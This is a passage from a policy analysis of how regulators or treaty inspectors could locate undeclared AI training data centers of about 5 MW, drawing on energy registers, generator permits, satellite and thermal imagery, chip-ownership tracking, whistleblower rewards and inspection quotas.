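Arizona appears to have no general register of data centers, so a verifier in Phoenix would have to ask the hub's two main utilities. The state's Corporation Commission regulates Arizona Public Service, but an elected board runs the Salt River Project. An order from the commission would therefore cover only some of the hub's meters.

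### The European reporting rules

Reporting under the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive comes closest to a ready-made register. Owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report by May 15 each year, unless the data center serves only defense or civil protection. They must provide information including the data center's name, owner, operator, municipality, start date, floor area, installed power and annual energy use. A regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2024 added details such as server capacity and the type of data center.

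This register has most of the fields useful for a search. An inspector could look up an address, compare the reported energy use with the meter reading and see who runs the building. But the entry for a colocation data center identifies the operator, not the tenants, and the reporting rules do not require operators to say whether the machines are training AI models.

The directive requires operators to publish the main figures, apart from trade secrets, but the 2024 regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep individual data centers' entries in the EU database confidential. The public can see only national and EU totals in the database. This rule is less restrictive than the American law, which allows answers to be used only for statistics. A German or Dutch regulator might be able to use the entries after a fairly modest change in the law, but a foreign inspectorate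 would need an explicit right of access.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 goes further than the EU required. It applies to data centers with at least 300 kW of connected load and set up a national register, which passes its data to the EU database. It also requires operators to tell each customer how much energy the customer's equipment used in the year. If the reference site is a tenant in Frankfurt, the landlord should therefore already have a figure for it, though that figure goes to the tenant and not to the state.

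Germany's coalition parties agreed in 2025 to cut the act back to what EU law requires. Raising the threshold to 500 kW would not affect a 5 MW site, but dropping the customer rule would remove the only duty that produces a number for each tenant.

Dutch data centers report under the EU rule to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO). Under a separate and much older rule, businesses of almost every kind must report every four years on the energy-saving measures they have taken if they use at least 50,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Those that use more than 10 million must also investigate further savings. The reference site uses about 53 million. An operator who described the building as a warehouse would still have to file these reports, so a missing one could draw attention to the site before anyone knew it was a data center.

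The European system is weak because many operators have not reported. The Commission's first assessment suggested that only about a third of the data centers in scope had. Most of the others were presumably late, confused or unaware of the new rule. Penalties are also small. The maximum fine under the German act is €100,000, less than a thousandth of the cost of the reference site's chips at recent exchange rates.

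### Allocation and licensing in Singapore

Singapore regulates new data centers before they are built. The government paused approvals in 2019, and since 2022 it has released capacity in competitive rounds. The first round gave about 80 MW to four operators, and EDB announced the second, a provisional 200 MW, in August. The average award in the second round is 50 MW, ten times the capacity of the reference site. Officials know each winner, its planned capacity and its energy-efficiency commitments.

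A new 5 MW data center with no allocation would be conspicuous here because the authorities have so few projects to track. The allocation records are much less help with capacity that was already running, because a tenant could move its machines into an existing hall without needing a new allocation.

A second Singaporean record, the electrical installation license, covers nearly every sizable business. Non-residential premises with an approved load above 45 kilovolt-amperes (roughly 45 kW) need one from the Energy Market Authority, and a licensed electrical worker has to take responsibility for the equipment. The license exists for safety and doesn't describe what the computers do, but it would give a verifier the name of a technician who had been inside and whom inspectors could interview.

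### Permits for backup generators

Most data centers have diesel backup generators, and environmental agencies often require permits for them because of their exhaust. Permit records are easier to obtain than energy data. Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality publishes the air permits it has issued to data centers, with the number and size of the engines at each address. In Phoenix, the county's air-quality department issues the permits. Texas allows many emergency engines under a general rule without individual registration, so the same equipment may have no permit in Dallas.

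A permit gives a rough upper limit on a building's load. Suppose the reference site had its own building and installed generators of 2.5 MW each. It would need three to carry 6 MW and might add a spare, for a total of 10 MW. An analyst who read the permit and allowed for one spare would conclude that the building could draw up to 7.5 MW. That is close enough to tell a small data center from an ordinary office, but not to establish what the building is for, because hospitals also have several large generators.

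European law has a lower threshold here too. The Medium Combustion Plant Directive covers engines with a fuel input between 1 and 50 MW, and authorities must keep a public register of them. A 2.5 MW generator that turns 40% of its fuel energy into electricity has an input of 6.25 MW, above the minimum. The register lists each plant's operator, address and industry code. For an outsider, this may be the best public record in Frankfurt or Amsterdam, because the EU doesn't publish individual entries from its data-center database.

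Generator permits miss two kinds of training site. One is a site in a colocation building, where the landlord usually owns the generators and the permit is in the landlord's name. The other is a site with few generators or none. Some training sites may be built this way because a company can restart an interrupted run from a saved copy, whereas a bank's payment system has to stay on. A verifier can therefore treat a permit as evidence that a site exists, but the lack of a permit is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

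### Who can read each record

The records differ most in who may see an individual entry.

| Record | Who may read individual entries | Updated | Names the tenant? | Shows AI training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | EIA, for statistics only | Yearly | Questions not yet published | Questions not yet published |
| Revised Form 861 | Public, but each entry is a utility's total | Yearly | No | No |
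| PJM registry | PJM and utilities | As utilities report customers | No | No |
| Dominion's GS-5 accounts | Dominion; regulators with legal access | With each bill | Only if the tenant is the customer | No |
| Texas SB 6 applications | Utility, grid operator, state commission | At each application | Only if the tenant applies | No |
| EU database and German register | National authorities and the Commission | Yearly | No | No |
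| Dutch energy-saving reports | RVO and local enforcement agencies | Every four years | If the tenant files | No |
| Singapore's capacity awards | Government agencies; winners are public | At each round | No | No |
| Generator permits | Usually public | When equipment changes | Rarely | No |

None of the existing records would prove whether a site is training AI. At best they show that a known load is a data center, and they usually cover only whoever owns the building or pays the bill.

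### Matching a register with the meters

An operator who hides a site from a treaty body is unlikely to report it in an energy survey. A register can still help if the reference site is missing from it, because the verifier can rule out the neighboring sites that are listed and then more easily notice a metered load with no matching entry.

Suppose that Virginia had its own register with a 1 MW threshold and that the law let the regulator use it for enforcement, which rules out EIA's survey. The regulator starts with the 201 steady loads from the earlier example: 150 lawful data centers, 50 other businesses and the reference site. The regulator compares the address of each meter with the addresses in the register. If r is the share of lawful data centers that filed, the number of loads with no match is:

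150 × (1 − r) + 50 + 1

If every filing is complete and accurate, 51 loads remain, made up of the reference site and 50 other businesses. The regulator can rule out most of those businesses without visiting them by checking records such as a hospital's health license or a paper mill's permit to discharge water. If it rules out all 50, only the reference site is left.

Filing will not be perfect, and the result depends heavily on how far it falls short.

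| Lawful data centers that file | Loads with no match | Left after clearing the 50 other businesses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 1 |
| 95% | 59 | 9 |
| 90% | 66 | 16 |
| One third | 151 | 101 |

With a 90% reporting rate, the match narrows the list from 201 candidates to 16, including the reference site, and a regulator could write to all 16 in an afternoon. If only a third report, roughly the rate in the first round of EU reporting, 101 candidates remain. Getting late filers to report would therefore help this search more than lowering the threshold from 500 kW to 300 kW, since the reference site is already far above both.

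Clerical errors also leave lawful sites on the list. The utility may have a subsidiary's name on the account and a billing address in another state. If 5% of the filings in the 90% case failed to match for such reasons, about seven more lawful sites would remain, for 23 in all. Matching by the meter's location avoids most of these errors. New buildings can also end up on the list, because their meters start running long before their first annual report is due.

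The match works less well when the site is a tenant. The landlord's building draws 54 MW, or about 473,000 MWh a year, and the landlord has filed, so the address matches. The regulator should then compare the energy as well. A report of only 420,500 MWh would leave a gap of 52,500 MWh, almost exactly the reference site's consumption. But a landlord has little reason to leave out a paying tenant, so most would report the full 473,000 MWh and the two figures would agree. The regulator would again need the landlord's figures for each tenant, which German landlords already have to produce.

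A matching entry also doesn't prove that a site complies with the treaty. If the reference site's operator obeyed the energy law but ignored the treaty, the site would be one of 151 data centers with a correct entry and would pass this test.

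## Looking at buildings and heat from outside

Computers at an unregistered site still turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Satellites and aircraft can photograph that equipment without help from the operator or the utility. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues expected that commercial satellites with sub-meter resolution could identify specialized cooling units, and they thought infrared imaging was particularly promising. A year later, Baker and colleagues were more cautious, listing satellite images only among the "less robust" supplements to their main methods, which include monitoring devices attached to AI chips and interviews with staff.

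### What an image shows

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment usually consists of rectangular units with fans on top.

The reference site would probably have only two of these features, because a medium-voltage feeder could supply it without its own substation. If it had its own building, it might have four generators and about five air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with fans that blow the heat into the air. The number of chillers is based on a common size that removes 1.1 MW of heat.

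Epoch AI's researchers need images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. A typical chiller fan is a little under a meter across, about three of those pixels. The researchers also use free 10-meter-pixel images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission, to see when builders clear land and put on roofs. If each chiller covers 28 square meters, all five would fill less than two Sentinel-2 pixels.

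### Estimating power from cooling units

Epoch AI's researchers often have no direct information about a data center's power, so they estimate it from the cooling. Jean-Stanislas Denain, one of the researchers, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that they can then relate power to computing capacity and construction cost. They estimate what each unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas give the power:

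IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity. The reference site's five 1.1 MW chillers and an assumed overhead of 1.1 imply 5 MW of IT power, and a peak PUE of 1.2 brings the total to 6 MW. Epoch AI uses 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most other operators, so it would probably estimate the site's total at 7 MW.

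The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit document implies almost exactly the same figure. But Epoch AI warns that cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate. Its analysis suggests that 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4, which for the reference site would mean a range of about 3.6 to 7 MW.

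Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes much larger errors. The researchers once applied their cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of its size. Amazon's standard data centers are a different problem because they have no obvious fans outside, though one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

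Cooling equipment also indicates a site's capacity rather than its load. The data centers in Epoch AI's catalog typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so an analyst can't work out a site's electricity use by counting its fans.

### Why the catalog covers only large sites

Epoch AI has cataloged 96 AI data centers with a combined IT capacity of 15.1 GW. They average 157 MW, about 31 times the capacity of the reference site. Seven are in Virginia, which has 451 data centers of all kinds.

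The researchers mostly choose sites by computing capacity and, with some exceptions, include only those that opened in 2024 or later. They usually start from a lead such as a company announcement, a news article or a social media post. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and noticed a large area of newly cleared land. They recognized the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. An undeclared 5 MW building probably wouldn't be in the news or have a familiar design.

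Epoch AI estimates that the catalog covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026 (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), up from 15% in November 2025. Because these are shares of capacity, a few dozen huge data centers can bring coverage to nearly half while most small sites are still missing. Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW are outside its catalog and could add up to a significant amount of computing. Another satellite survey, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, also concentrates on the largest sites.

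### Clymer's classifier

The best available test on smaller sites comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

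Four sites are too few to show that the classifier can't find small data centers. If it had a 50% chance of finding each one, it would miss all four about 6% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, missing all four rules out only detection rates above 53%. This calculation assumes that a 0.5 MW university cluster and a 3.2 MW site are equally hard to find.

The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites were in the sample. The classifier's true detection rate could be as low as 74% if it found ten out of ten, or 90% if it found thirty out of thirty.

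Clymer's sample contains no site close to the reference site. The classifier missed every site below 10 MW, and the largest site it missed was 3.2 MW, so the sample has nothing between those sizes. The classifier could start to fail at 4 MW or 9 MW, and the reference site could be on either side of that threshold.

Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-positive rate. In a metropolitan area with 500,000 buildings, a classifier that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce 500 wrong addresses.

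### From 100,000 chips down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten also approach the question through the equipment a data center needs. They assume about 1 kW of power per H100-equivalent, while Scher and Thiergart estimate about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW each. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, except that the equipment in the top row comes from Epoch AI's images of very large sites and the reference site's row is an estimate.

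| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else similar equipment is common | Do satellite images work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Long rows of chillers or cooling towers | Few places | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Much larger buildings | Yes |
| Reference site (3,850 H100s) | 6 MW | About five air-cooled chillers, or a small set of cooling towers | Hospitals, hotels and large offices | Uncertain |
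| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices | No |
| 100 | 100 kW | Two to six small cooling units with outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings | No |

The change between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents comes mainly from cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water. These towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so the reference site is at the lower end of the range where an operator might choose them. At 100 H100-equivalents, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container, and its outdoor units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

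Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a row of cooling towers looks out of place on a 10 MW data center because the building may cover only 2,000 square meters. In a 2018 federal survey, 43% of American commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But nearly all of the country's roughly 5.9 million commercial buildings were below that size, so about 175,000 of the smaller ones had a cooling tower. An analyst would need to look at how many towers a small building has, as well as whether it has any.

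Comparing the cooling equipment with the size of the building could make air-cooled sites easier to recognize too. At the same density, the reference site would need about 1,000 square meters. Offices need very roughly 100 watts of cooling per square meter, so the site's five chillers could cool about 55,000 square meters of offices. A hospital might have the same chillers, but it would be a much larger building. This suggests a careful analyst could recognize some 5 MW sites that a general-purpose classifier would miss. In a hub, however, the method would also pick out the lawful data centers next door.

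Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures, with details down to centimeters, and can photograph a building from the side. Koopmanschap and Barten think aerial images would still be partly useful for a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents. A domestic regulator could probably arrange such flights, but a foreign inspectorate would need permission to use the airspace.

Clymer's classifier is the only open research behind Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW limit. It can show that sites of that size can be detected, but not how small a site anyone, including an intelligence agency, could find. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could stay hidden if their operators actively concealed them.

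### Can a satellite separate 6 MW of heat?

The sharpest commercial thermal images now have a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu, a British company, began selling them from its HotSat-2 satellite in June 2026 (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026) and has since released the first images from HotSat-3 (SatNews, *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises*, 2026). The public alternative, the American Landsat satellite program, has a thermal resolution of 100 meters and provides one image every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating city temperatures.

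Thermal satellites mostly record the temperature of surfaces, because air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths they use. Most of a data center's heat leaves as warm air, so the satellite would record the warm chillers more readily than the 6 MW itself. Researchers at Arizona State University report that air leaves a data center's condensers 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) warmer than the air around it. Suppose the tops of the five chillers are 11°C warmer than their surroundings and cover 140 square meters. Averaged over a larger pixel, the warming is:

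pixel warming ≈ 11°C × chiller area ÷ pixel area

| Thermal image | Area of one pixel | Chillers' share | Warming from the chillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotSat-2, 3.5 m | 12 m² | About 11 pixels in total | Several °C |
| Landsat, 100 m | 10,000 m² | 1.4% of one pixel | 0.15°C |
| NASA dataset, 500 m | 250,000 m² | 0.06% of one pixel | 0.006°C |

Landsat could not separate the site from its neighbors, because sunlight alone can make a dark roof tens of degrees hotter than a pale one. In a thermal image with 3.5-meter pixels, the chillers should appear as a small warm patch. Each chiller is narrower than a pixel, so its heat would be blended with the cooler ground beside it, but several degrees of contrast would probably remain. If the next building were 30 meters away, its equipment would be about nine pixels from the patch, and an analyst could tell the two apart. Images taken before dawn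 would work best, because the roofs have lost most of the day's heat while the computers are still running.

SatVu (2025) published an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-meter resolution. The company says the image distinguishes active chillers, transformers and electrical yards from idle ones, which would help a verifier check whether a building is in use. But SatVu sells such images, and the mine is one of the largest data centers in the United States, so this example doesn't show that the method works on a 6 MW site.

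Much coarser satellite images, with 500-meter pixels, would mostly show a verifier new buildings, whatever was inside them. In a widely reported satellite study, Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge and colleagues did find that land around data centers warmed by about 2°C on average, and by up to 9°C in some places. Fortune (2026) reported that the effect extended 6.2 miles (10 kilometers). However, Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, points out that the study used 500-meter data and that most of its sites were only 10 to 20 MW. Judge argues that concrete roofs and parking lots are enough to explain the warming. The calculation above supports that view, since even a 20 MW site's chillers would warm a 500-meter pixel by only about 0.02°C, although their exhaust might also warm some of the ground nearby.

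The Arizona researchers measured air temperature directly in the Phoenix hub. Between June and October 2025, they drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers, ranging from a 36 MW building in Mesa to a 169 MW campus in Chandler (Arizona State University, *Turning down the heat from data centers*, 2026). Air downwind averaged 1.3 to 1.6°F (0.7 to 0.9°C) warmer than air upwind, with a maximum difference of 4°F (2.2°C). The researchers detected the warming up to a third of a mile (about 500 meters) away.

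Given these measurements, driving around a hub is unlikely to locate the reference site. If warming is proportional to heat and the 36 MW building produced the average effect, a 6 MW site would warm the air downwind by only 0.2 to 0.3°F (0.1 to 0.15°C). A larger data center within a third of a mile upwind could easily mask that warming.

### A small building or a hall in a large one

If the reference site has its own building, good images could give a verifier its address, construction date and rough capacity. A 3.5-meter thermal image might confirm that the cooling is running. The verifier could then ask the utility about that one address or check whether it appears in a register. The images would not show whether the computers are used for AI training, web hosting or banking, because all of these need the same kind of cooling.

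If the site is a hall in the landlord's 60 MW building, images are much less useful. An analyst could easily identify the building as a data center, but that information is already on the landlord's website. With an error factor of 1.4, the estimate of the building's IT capacity would run from about 43 to 84 MW, a range eight times the tenant's 5 MW. Many large buildings also share chilled water between halls, so the tenant's heat may leave through the same chillers as everyone else's.

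In a building where each hall has its own rooftop units, a thermal image might show that an empty hall was now in use, but not who had moved in. Even at the giant sites in its catalog, Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know which companies use the computers or how much capacity each one has. If the training site replaced another tenant and used the existing cooling, satellite images from before and after the move could look the same.

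## Narrowing a hub to a list of sites to inspect

A verifier with legal access could combine meter readings, registers and images in a single search. The cheapest checks come first, so that the expensive ones have to cover fewer sites:

1. List every steady load in the chosen size range, including tenants behind a landlord's meter.
2. Remove the loads that registers and landlords' records explain.
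3. Rank the remaining sites by evidence that does not depend on electricity records.
4. Inspect the sites in that order.

### A search of an invented hub

Every number for this hub is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The hub has 300 lawful users with steady loads between 3 and 10 MW. Of these, 110 have their own meters and 190 are tenants in colocation buildings. The hub also has ten undeclared training sites, each the size of the reference site. Six have their own meters and four are tenants.

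In the first step, the utility searches its accounts and the landlords hand over each tenant's metered use. This finds nine of the ten training sites. The tenth is still installing its computers and draws only 2 MW, below the 3 MW limit. Without the landlords' records, the list would have 115 entries instead of 309, but it would miss all four training sites that are tenants.

In the second step, the verifier removes an entry from the list if its reported energy use matches the meter reading and either a license or the landlord's records show what the site does. This clears 260 lawful users, but it also wrongly clears one training site, a tenant listed in its landlord's records as a web-hosting company.

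| Stage (all numbers assumed) | Lawful users | Training sites | Total | Training sites lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 300 | 10 | 310 | – |
| After listing loads | 300 | 9 | 309 | 1 |
| After removing explained loads | 40 | 8 | 48 | 1 |
| Ten highest-ranked sites | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

The third step ranks the 48 remaining sites, of which one in six is a training site. The verifier has two further kinds of evidence. Suppliers' records show large deliveries of AI chips to 75% of the training sites and 10% of the lawful ones. Technicians or former employees describe AI servers at 50% of the training sites and 25% of the lawful ones. Each piece of evidence changes the odds as follows:

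odds after = odds before × (share of training sites with the evidence ÷ share of lawful sites with it)

The odds that a site is a training site start at 8 to 40, or 1 to 5. A delivery record multiplies them by 7.5 and a staff account doubles them, so a site with both has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

In the fourth step, each inspection costs $40,000, and the inspectors recognize every undeclared training site they visit.

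| Evidence (all numbers assumed) | Training sites | Lawful users | Share that are training sites | Cost of inspecting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery record and staff account | 3 | 1 | 75% | $160,000 |
| Delivery record only | 3 | 3 | 50% | $240,000 |
| Staff account only | 1 | 9 | 10% | $400,000 |
| Neither | 1 | 27 | 4% | $1,120,000 |

Inspecting the top ten sites costs $400,000 and finds six training sites. Inspecting the other 38 would cost $1.52 million and find two more. Inspecting all 309 sites on the original list would cost only $12.4 million, about a tenth of the price of one reference site's chips. Time is a tighter limit than money. A team that made two visits a week would finish the top ten in five weeks but would need three years for all 309, and a training site could complete a dozen 90-day runs in that time.

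The 261 entries removed in the second step are not checked again unless the verifier audits some of them. Visiting 26 of them at random would have a 10% chance of including the one wrongly cleared site. The audit is better at revealing widespread failure, since if 5% of the removed entries were training sites, 26 visits would find at least one about 74% of the time.

The example's assumption of ten undeclared sites is generous. If only one remained among the 40 lawful users, a site flagged by the same two pieces of evidence would have a 27% chance of being a training site instead of 75%, because the base rate would be lower.

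Multiplying the ratios also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent within each group. A supplier's invoice and the buyer's accounts record the same purchase, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten treat power records and images as independent because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. Images could therefore add a third ratio, at least for a site in its own building.

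### Tracking chips to their owners

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because they doubt that a search would reliably find clusters of about 5,000 chips hidden by a state. They expect finding them to get harder as chips do more work per watt.

They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. For example, a rule requiring countries to declare every data center above 5 MW might cover sites that run classified government networks, which governments would be reluctant to open. Inspectors who did get in would look for AI chips anyway.

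Finally, they argue that chips are easier to follow from the start because fewer than 20 fabrication plants make them. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one, ASML, makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

Scher and Thiergart still want governments to monitor both chips and data-center construction, though they think focusing on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where the opposition is less determined. In a hub, sales records can identify who bought chips but may not show where the chips are now. Meter readings are tied to an address, but they don't show what is inside the building.

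Tracking from the factory also misses chips that companies bought before tracking began. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, expects governments to locate a very large share of existing chips when the treaty starts. Ownership estimates give some idea of how many of those chips governments could find from public information.

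Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. These figures are probably H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI separately estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

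The remainder includes chips that are not hidden. According to Epoch AI, the other owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies and national AI projects. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but it would also be enough to equip 260 reference sites.

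"Traced" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Epoch AI estimated most of the ownership of the 15.7 million chips from company accounts and analysts' reports, and nobody followed the chips by serial number to a building. For example, Nvidia has disclosed that its largest four or five customers provide about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divided that half among the customers using analysts' estimates, then checked the result against what Microsoft and Meta spend on equipment and buildings.

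Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the dataset behind the count, does not cover where the chips are or who uses them. A company with a million traced chips could have 3,850 of them in an undeclared hall without changing the total. A 1% error in the total of 15.7 million would equal the number of chips in 41 reference sites.

The count is more useful for deciding whom to ask. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies have enough capacity to train frontier models. A government could follow those companies' purchases, and cloud providers could share records of customers who rent large amounts of capacity. A list of about a dozen companies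 would be too short for this search, because many more could afford the reference site's chips, which cost about $120 million.

A purchase of that size would be 0.3% of Oracle's annual capital spending in 2025, but it would stand out in the accounts of a mid-size company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chips smuggled to China, describes a broker who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker. The order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions, so a seller's visit doesn't guarantee that chips go, or stay, where they should.

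The study also describes a subtraction similar to the one for a substation, but using chips instead of megawatts. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's staff found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would need around 100 MW of IT capacity, enough for twenty reference sites. An investigator could ask Megaspeed to explain the gap, which doesn't prove smuggling because some chips could have been in storage or in transit.

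Trade statistics allow a coarser version of the same check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap suggests that chips are dropping out of official records, but it doesn't show which companies or buildings they passed through.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or 3% of the world's stock. No treaty register was in place, so the figure is a poor forecast of how many chips would go unregistered under a treaty. It does show that delivery records can be off by far more chips than a small site holds.

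Chips that report their location would close part of this gap. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a check in which a chip answers a coded message from a server at a known location. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 0.4 milliseconds puts the chip within 40 km of the server.

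That could place a chip in the Frankfurt hub, but the verifier would still need meters or inspections to find the building. Current chips also lack this feature, and Rahman expects them to lack it for as long as they remain in use.

### Staff, whistleblowers and inspections on request

People who install or maintain the computers can report what the machines are and who runs them, which a meter cannot show. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence as three layers of verification. All three could start without new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Intelligence may work without the other country's permission, but it is harder for third parties to check.

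Rahman suggests modeling a reward program on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The incentive to report would then depend heavily on the size of the penalty. A fine equal to the price of the reference site's chips would earn an informant $12 million to $36 million. The maximum fine under Germany's energy-efficiency law would earn at most €30,000, which is little compensation for risking a career.

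The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer such rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. It would not cover unauthorized training, so Rahman proposes a parallel program for that.

Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private operators but not against states, since a program in one country has little influence over another government's staff. Rahman based these ratings on judgment rather than measurement, and assumed a large operation spread over many places. A single 5 MW site would have far fewer employees who could come forward. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar point about small sites in general, which also leave fewer public documents.

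Inspectors usually have to follow up a tip or a delivery record with a visit. In a challenge inspection, one party to an agreement asks to inspect a particular site at short notice. According to MIRI, the draft treaty lets the United States and China inspect sites at random as well as on suspicion. Rahman rates these inspections as moderately effective against both companies and states.

Rahman cites as a precedent the United States and Russia inspecting each other's nuclear sites, which he says happened 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. But 18 was the New START treaty's annual limit for each side, and the inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

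With the same quota of 18 visits a year for the whole country, a foreign inspectorate could visit the ten highest-ranked sites in the invented hub within a year. It would need almost three years to visit all 48 and 17 years to visit the original 309. A domestic regulator with its own inspectors might be able to work from a loosely ranked list, but a treaty body with so few visits could not.

### When one run needs several sites

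If one training run uses several sites, the verifier has several chances to find part of it. Suppose the verifier has a chance p of finding each site and the chances are independent. The chance of missing one site is 1 − p, and the chance of missing all N sites is (1 − p)^N. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 5% and N = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

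| Chance of finding each site | 1 site | 5 sites | 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 25% | 25% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Nobody has measured p for small data centers. The 60% row matches the invented hub, where the verifier had the landlords' records and found six of ten sites with ten inspections. The 25% row is Epoch AI's median assumption for the share of smuggled computing capacity that is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. Epoch AI based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. An outsider without access to customer accounts might do no better than the first two rows.

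The weakest assumption here is that the search finds or misses each site independently. Sites that serve the same training run probably share an owner, a chip supplier or a kind of building, so a gap in the search that hides one may hide them all. If all twenty sites are tenants and the verifier cannot get landlords' records, finding any of them may be as hard as if there were only one.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the verifier gets the records it needs, and it then has a 10% chance of finding each site. Without the records, it finds none. The average chance per site is still 5%, but the chance of finding at least one of twenty is now:

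0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 44%

If detection were perfectly correlated across sites, so that the verifier found either all of them or none, the chance of finding at least one would be only 5%. For a fixed average p, shared gaps of this kind always lower that chance. They do not change the average number of sites found, which is one in all three cases (20 × 5%), because the verifier fails more often but finds several sites at once when it succeeds.

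Repeating the search has the same limitation. If a register entry leads the verifier to wrongly clear a site, that site will probably pass again the next year, so the 5% chance does not apply independently to the second search. Changing the method, for example by interviewing technicians after a search of meters, would make the chances more independent.

Links between sites can also help the verifier once it has found one of them. Rahman and MIRI both argue that inspecting a single site can produce evidence that exposes the wider operation. Purchase orders, serial numbers, payment records and staff who worked at more than one address could provide leads. Similarly, Epoch AI says that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier deals.

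The benefit depends on how often the leads work. Suppose finding one site gives the verifier a 50% chance of tracing each of the others. With twenty sites and an independent 5% chance of finding each directly, the average number found rises from one to about seven. In the model where the search depends on getting the right records, the average rises to about five. Both figures assume the operator kept records that connect the sites, or that someone who knows about the connection will talk.

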